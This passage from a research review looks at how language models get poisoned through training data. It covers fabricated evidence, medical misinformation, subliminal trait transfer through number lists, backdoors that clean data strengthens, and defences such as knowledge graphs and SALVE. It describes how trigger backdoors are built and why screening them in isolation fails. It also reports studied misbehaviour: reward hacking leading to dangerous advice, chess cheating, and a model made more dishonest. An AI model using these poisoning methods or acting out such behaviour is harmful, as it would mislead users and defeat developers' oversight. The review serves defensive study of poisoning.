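The explanation with the most support resembles Ren and colleagues' weighting rule. Training in small batches tends to lead to parameters where the gradients of different examples agree. In the first stage, agreement between a reliable definition and its questions helps the model, so training may move it to parameters where their gradients align. In the second stage, a training step on a definition tagged as reliable would then also improve the model's answers to questions it hasn't seen.

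Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients before the second stage and found that they did agree more for the reliable tag. Larger batches also weakened the effect, as this explanation predicts, but they made the model worse at everything, so the batch-size result is hard to interpret.

The model might also store the two kinds of definition differently and learn to retrieve only the reliable kind. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to identify which tag an alias had come with. The classifier failed for definitions in the usual word order, so the model probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers. However, *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that activations do record roughly how recently a model trained on something.

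Under either explanation, the model still needs a standard for judging which data to trust. The questions and answers in the first stage provided one, and the researchers had made sure they were consistent. If an attacker supplied both the false claims and plenty of text that seemed to confirm them, the same process would teach the model to trust the attacker. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model in the same way, without any attacker.

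### Sources in real training data

*The SMeL Test* (2025) notes that developers usually pretrain models on documents without information about where they came from, so a model can distinguish sources mainly by style. Style is easy to fake, though, because anyone can use a language model to write like an encyclopaedia.

A developer can instead add the source to each document. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text and found that models learned faster. Scrambled addresses also helped, which suggests that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source. An attacker can't forge an address that the developer's own crawler records, but can still post on a trusted site, which is why Graf and colleagues' simulated attack used comment sections.

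Later work found little sign that models weigh sources during training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught a 70-billion-parameter Llama model false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, using 40,000 model-written documents for each fact. They rewrote the documents to credit the claims to respected institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, and the model believed the claims about equally. Whether the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly mattered much more. This suggests that models don't automatically discount claims from obscure sources. It isn't a direct test of implicit meta-learning, though, because no source had a record of being right or wrong and all the documents about a fact agreed.

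Two studies suggest that models can trust false information in prompts, though they don't show whether the same happens in training. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a source's answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 0%. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on many documents that each began with a fact in a marked field. On some tests, the model then believed new false facts in that field almost as readily as if it had been trained on documents about them, so anyone who can write in such a field can exploit the model's trust in it.

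Fabricated evidence can also easily mislead a model's judgement. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 recognised 95% of a set of difficult false claims. After it saw fabricated evidence for them, the figure fell to 39%, and five rounds of refining the evidence reduced it to 25%. This is a good reason to look for a standard outside both the model and the data.

### Medical misinformation

Medicine has such standards because researchers have spent decades organising its established facts into databases. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues used a language model to write false medical text and added it to the Pile, a public training set. NYU Langone, the medical centre that led the work, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. That share of Souly and colleagues' largest training set would be 2.6 million tokens,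 about six times as many as their 250 poisoned documents contained.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8%, but the models' scores on standard benchmarks didn't change. This is probably because benchmarks cover a whole field, while the poisoned data covers only a few subjects. If three questions out of 1,000 concern a poisoned subject, getting all three wrong lowers the score by at most 0.3 percentage points. Benchmarks also tend to test textbook knowledge, which a model can keep while giving dangerous advice in longer answers. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that developers shouldn't use benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety.

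Alber and colleagues' defence uses a *biomedical knowledge graph*, a database of medical concepts and the established relations between them. It might record that metformin treats type 2 diabetes. A program can break an answer into such claims and flag any that the graph doesn't support. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about four in five of its flags were correct. The check doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer, and it runs almost in real time on ordinary hardware.

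### From answers to training documents

The researchers applied this check to the models' outputs, not to the training data. This protects users from errors of any origin, including hallucinations. However, it doesn't remove the falsehoods the model learned, so anyone who runs the model without the check gets the harmful answers.

Using the check on training data would require a much lower false positive rate. If half the answers in the simulation were harmful, the published figures imply that the check wrongly flagged about a fifth of the sound ones. At that rate, deleting everything flagged would remove about a fifth of the good medical text. Documents are also usually longer than answers. A check that wrongly flags 1% of claims would flag about 39% of sound documents that contain 50 claims.

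The program would also have to work out what a document asserts. An article that debunks a myth about vaccines has to mention the myth, and a history of medicine describes treatments that doctors have abandoned. New research is even harder to check, because a true discovery has no support in the graph until somebody adds it. A trainer could flag only claims that contradict the graph, but would then miss invented claims on subjects the graph doesn't cover.

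The graph also needs protection. Many graphs draw on published papers, and in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could corrupt one with papers written by a language model. Few subjects outside medicine have a graph this thorough. A sports database could flag "Fort Worth Astros" as an error, but no database can settle a matter of opinion, such as whether Citroen is better than Renault.

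*TRACE* (2025) uses a model of about a billion parameters to score the reliability of web text. The test articles came from sources absent from the model's training data, so it had to judge the content instead of remembering which sites were reliable. Such a model could help with unfamiliar sites, but its standard of reliability comes from whoever assigned the training scores.

A developer could perhaps save work by checking only a sample of claims from each website against a knowledge graph and giving less weight to all the text from sites whose claims often fail. Averaging over many claims would make a modest false positive rate less harmful. This method would catch a site full of misinformation, but not a few false articles on an otherwise reliable site.

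With learned weights, an example counts as normal if training on it would improve the model's results on a clean set. With implicit meta-learning, a source counts as normal if its earlier claims fitted the rest of the data. With a knowledge graph, a claim counts as normal if it matches what experts have recorded. Somebody has to vouch for the clean set and the graph, while a source's reputation comes from the training data itself. An attacker can get past these tests with poisoned examples that improve results on the clean set, false claims attributed to a trusted source, or claims that the graph doesn't cover. The tests also apply to each example, source or claim separately, so they can miss poison that does harm only in combination with other data.

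## Poisoned data whose effect depends on the data around it

Screening examples one at a time works only if whatever makes an example harmful is in the example itself. Experiments on *subliminal learning* by Cloud and colleagues (2025) suggest that it may not be. In these experiments, a model picked up a trait from training data unrelated to the trait, such as lists of random-looking numbers.

### Number lists that carry a preference

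Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. A *teacher* model receives a hidden instruction to love cats, and then continues thousands of short lists of numbers.
2. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tune a *student*, usually a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
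4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned students on 25,800 such lists. A student trained with a very restricted form of LoRA named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% when training could change all the parameters.

Each list is a good answer to a request for numbers and contains no visible hint of cats. Researchers still disagree about how the lists transmit the preference. One proposal is that when a model becomes more likely to produce the word "owl", it also becomes more likely to produce certain unrelated tokens, including some numbers.

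More worrying traits can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists, which contained no names and no French, answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. In another test, training on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess raised the share of games in which the student tried to cheat from 10.9% to 58.3%. In both tests, the student also trained on the teacher's probabilities for other possible tokens, which an attacker who can only plant text could not supply.

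### What the transfer depends on

Transfer depends heavily on the starting model. In the original experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, although Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. Transfer can also fail when the models share a base. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, tried the standard method on four models and got meaningful transfer in only one.

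The wording around the lists also matters. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen.

Feng and colleagues found that many ways of limiting how freely a model can change make the transfer stronger, and that training all the parameters also produces it but needs far more data. These results count against the conclusion of Nief and colleagues that the transfer was entirely an artefact of LoRA, which they drew because it vanished when they trained all the parameters.

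A trait can also pass through data that no biased model wrote. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) started with 740,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset. They kept the 25,000 pairs in which an instruction to be sycophantic most increased a model's preference for the answer already marked as better. Students trained on this selection became more sycophantic than students trained on a random one, and the effect held across unrelated models. Every pair was ordinary data, so the corruption came only from which pairs were selected.

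### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can turn nearly harmless poison into a working backdoor. They named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose remedies supposedly get stronger when diluted.

Their teacher was Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 number lists for prompts containing the trigger, the name Michael. The same model without the instruction wrote clean lists for prompts with other names or no name. The filter accepted only lists of 5 to 10 whole numbers and rejected any that contained numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 13 or 666.

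The researchers then gave the students ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story. A student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone never responded in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, the student responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Adding clean lists also makes training longer, so Clarke and colleagues trained a student on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture. It still never answered in German. Even 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones produced at most 4% German answers in any run. When they removed names from all the prompts, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

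After seeing each of 50,000 poisoned lists and a million clean ones only once, the student answered Michael in German 84% of the time.

### Birds, reward hacking and handwritten digits

Three other experiments show that the effect doesn't require subliminal learning:

| Poisoned data | Trigger | Unwanted behaviour | Poison alone | Poison with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names | The name Michael | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
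| Answers that game a grading rule | A system prompt | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits 0 to 4 labelled "7" | A white patch | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird names come from an 1838 book. Clarke and colleagues used 600 poisoned examples and added 20,000 examples with names from the same book that are still in use. The figures for this experiment are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as positive, all from a second model, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century character. Many of the others contained old-fashioned fragments, but these fragments also appeared only when the prompt mentioned Michael.

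The second experiment concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the letter of a grading rule instead of doing the task well. One task was to define "genetic algorithm", with the answer graded on its share of technical words, and the poisoned answer was just a string of technical words. According to the system prompt, the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. Some trainers use prompts like this hoping that the model will link the bad behaviour to the prompt and behave well without it.

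The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under this prompt, so the poison alone did little. The model that reached 15.7% was trained on a mixture with fewer poisoned examples, 194 instead of 970. In one answer, it told a worried relative that button batteries are safe to swallow. Under an ordinary system prompt, its rate stayed at about 4.5%, so a test without the trigger would have missed this case of emergent misalignment.

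In the digit experiment, the poisoned data was 500 digits, and the clean data was 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. The 60.5% is for 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch, although the training data contained no poisoned examples of these digits. On digits from 0 to 4, the poison alone already had a strong effect, but any ordinary test would reveal it, because the classifier also labelled 83.5% of them as 7 when they had no patch. Adding the clean data removed the errors on digits without the patch but left the errors on digits with it.

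### Which clean data has this effect

The clean data works best when it closely resembles the poisoned examples but lacks both the trigger and the trait. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers reduced the effect to zero, while replacing half only weakened it. In the bird experiment, clean data with modern names for the same species as in the poisoned examples had the strongest effect, and general instructions had none.

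In the reward-hacking experiment, the effect depended less strictly on the clean data. The poison alone led to 6.7% misaligned answers, compared with 9.7% when the clean data was general instructions and 6.0% when it was mathematics problems.

An attacker may therefore not need to supply the clean data. A developer could accidentally complete the backdoor by adding good examples of the same task, which is a natural way to improve a dataset.

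The number of poisoned examples still matters. Among 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect on Qwen3-8B, while 500 made it answer 18% of prompts containing the trigger in German. With 500 poisoned lists, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average training batch held less than one poisoned list. Poison in pretraining data can be far rarer than that, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. Their language models were small, they made the poison themselves, and nearly all the fine-tuning used LoRA. They also did not find this dependence on clean data with a dataset of risky financial advice, which made the model misaligned on its own.

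### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with *ridge regression*, which fits data by choosing a weight for each feature while penalising large weights. Suppose an example can have two features, the task (a request to continue a number list) and the trigger (the name Michael). The regression predicts the amount of the trait by adding the weights of the features present. A poisoned example has both features and a target of 1, while a clean example has only the task and a target of 0.

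In a simple version, training chooses the weights *t* for the task and *g* for the trigger that minimise

n_p(1 − t − g)² + n_c t² + t² + g²

where *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The first two terms are the errors on the data, and the last two are the penalty.

With only poisoned examples, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. The penalty is lowest when the weights are equal, so each ends up at about a half. Clean examples make it costly to give the task any weight, so the trigger has to account for the trait. With 100 poisoned examples, the weights are:

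| Clean examples | Weight of the task | Weight of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

When someone called Michael asks for a story, the prompt contains the trigger but not the task, so only the trigger's weight affects the answer.

In this version the trigger starts at a half, whereas the real students started near zero. Clarke and colleagues assume that a network represents the task much more strongly than a single name. A strong feature can explain the trait with a small weight, which costs little under the penalty, so the student blames nearly everything on the task. In their full model, the share of the trait that appears with the trigger is

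L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

*a* and *c* measure how heavily the penalty discourages using the task and the trigger, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task. The simple version sets all three to 1. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and *q* = 1, *L* is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. If *q* is 0, *L* stays at 0.03 however much clean data there is. With only 400 poisoned examples, *L* cannot exceed 0.21, which fits the finding that too little poison has no effect.

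According to the formula, with 5,000 poisoned lists and 5,000 clean ones, adding another clean list strengthens the backdoor about as much as adding another poisoned one. With only 1,000 clean lists, another clean one strengthens it more than 20 times as much as another poisoned one. This complicates sorting examples into good and bad, because clean lists also count as corrupted if a corrupted example is one that pushes the model towards unwanted behaviour.

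Measurements inside the students partly support this explanation. Clarke and colleagues measured how far an instruction to answer in German shifts the original model's representations. A student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists had shifted 14% as far in that direction for prompts with the name Michael and 7% as far for prompts with other names, although its answers showed no sign of the shift. A student trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones had shifted 82% as far for prompts with Michael.

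The formula predicts that poisoned data alone never works, but a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones. The formula also leaves out batches, so it can't explain why too much clean data sometimes weakens the effect.

### Judging examples or subsets in isolation

A language model that reads the German teacher's lists will find only numbers. An influence score takes more of the surrounding data into account, because it comes from a model trained on the whole mixture. But if the regression model is right, the clean lists would also get high scores for supporting the backdoor, even when the defender knows the trigger.

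Testing a suspicious subset alone can mislead a developer. A developer who fine-tuned a copy of the model on only the 5,000 poisoned lists would see no German answers, even with the right trigger, and might approve the lists. If the developer then added another supplier's clean lists and the backdoor appeared, that supplier would seem to be at fault.

Searching the data for the unwanted behaviour can fail as well. *Winter Soldier*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, demonstrated *indirect poisoning*, in which neither the trigger nor the target behaviour appears in the training data. Instead, the poisoned text pushes the model's parameters in roughly the direction that training on the target behaviour would. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough to teach models a secret response to a secret prompt. The researchers wanted to let the owner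 of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it. A quality filter could still catch the poisoned text.

### The cost of testing mixtures

A developer can instead test the data in the combinations the model will train on. One run on the full mixture requires no extra training, since the developer has to train the model anyway. But a single run may miss a weak backdoor, even if the tests include the trigger. In three identical runs with 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, the highest rate of German answers was 30% in one run and 0% in the other two.

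If the full mixture fails the tests, the developer still has to find out why. With ten datasets, leaving out each in turn takes ten more runs. In the German experiment, however, this would implicate both the poisoned lists and the clean ones, because leaving out either would remove the backdoor. Approving data for any future mixture is much harder, because ten datasets form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in total, and 20 form more than a million. In *Winter Soldier*, training a model with 1.4 billion parameters took 128 GPU-hours. At that rate, testing all 1,023 combinations once would take one GPU about 15 years.

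In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects. They had to fine-tune and test a model to score each candidate, which they call expensive and noisy, so they used a small model and datasets of about 150 examples. They also mention that a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out, after release, to have made the model more dishonest.

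One option that takes less work is to remove the features that distinguish the sources, such as templates or tags, before mixing the data. Clarke and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. Removing the names did stop the German backdoor, and the researchers didn't need to know which lists were poisoned. But in ordinary text, almost any name, topic or turn of phrase could be the trigger, and a developer can't remove them all.

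### Finding the instruction behind a dataset

Hu and colleagues offer a more promising method, SALVE, which examines a dataset as a whole without fine-tuning a student. It looks for the system prompt that would make a model most likely to write the data. It first uses gradients to find a *soft prompt*, a set of numbers used in place of words. It then has the model put the soft prompt into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

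In tests on number lists from teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also recovered the preference from lists that had failed to pass it on to a student model, so it might detect poison that seems harmless when tested alone. On randomly chosen preference data, it almost always returned a generic prompt, which suggests that false alarms may be rare.

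Hu and colleagues report that SALVE also works when unrelated data is mixed in, but they tested only datasets built to carry a hidden trait. A single prompt may describe only the strongest influence on a dataset. If 5% of the lists came from a teacher that answered Michael in German, SALVE would have to ignore the other 95% and recover an instruction that applied to one name. Nobody has reported testing this on Clarke and colleagues' data.

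If the check is to train a model on the mixture and test it, the data counts as normal when the model behaves well, so whoever chose the test questions sets the standard. The test fails when those questions leave out the trigger, and its result may no longer hold once somebody adds more data. Under SALVE, a dataset counts as normal if the instruction that best explains it is harmless. That standard depends partly on the model that writes the instruction and partly on the person who reads it, and both could miss a small amount of poison in a large and varied dataset.
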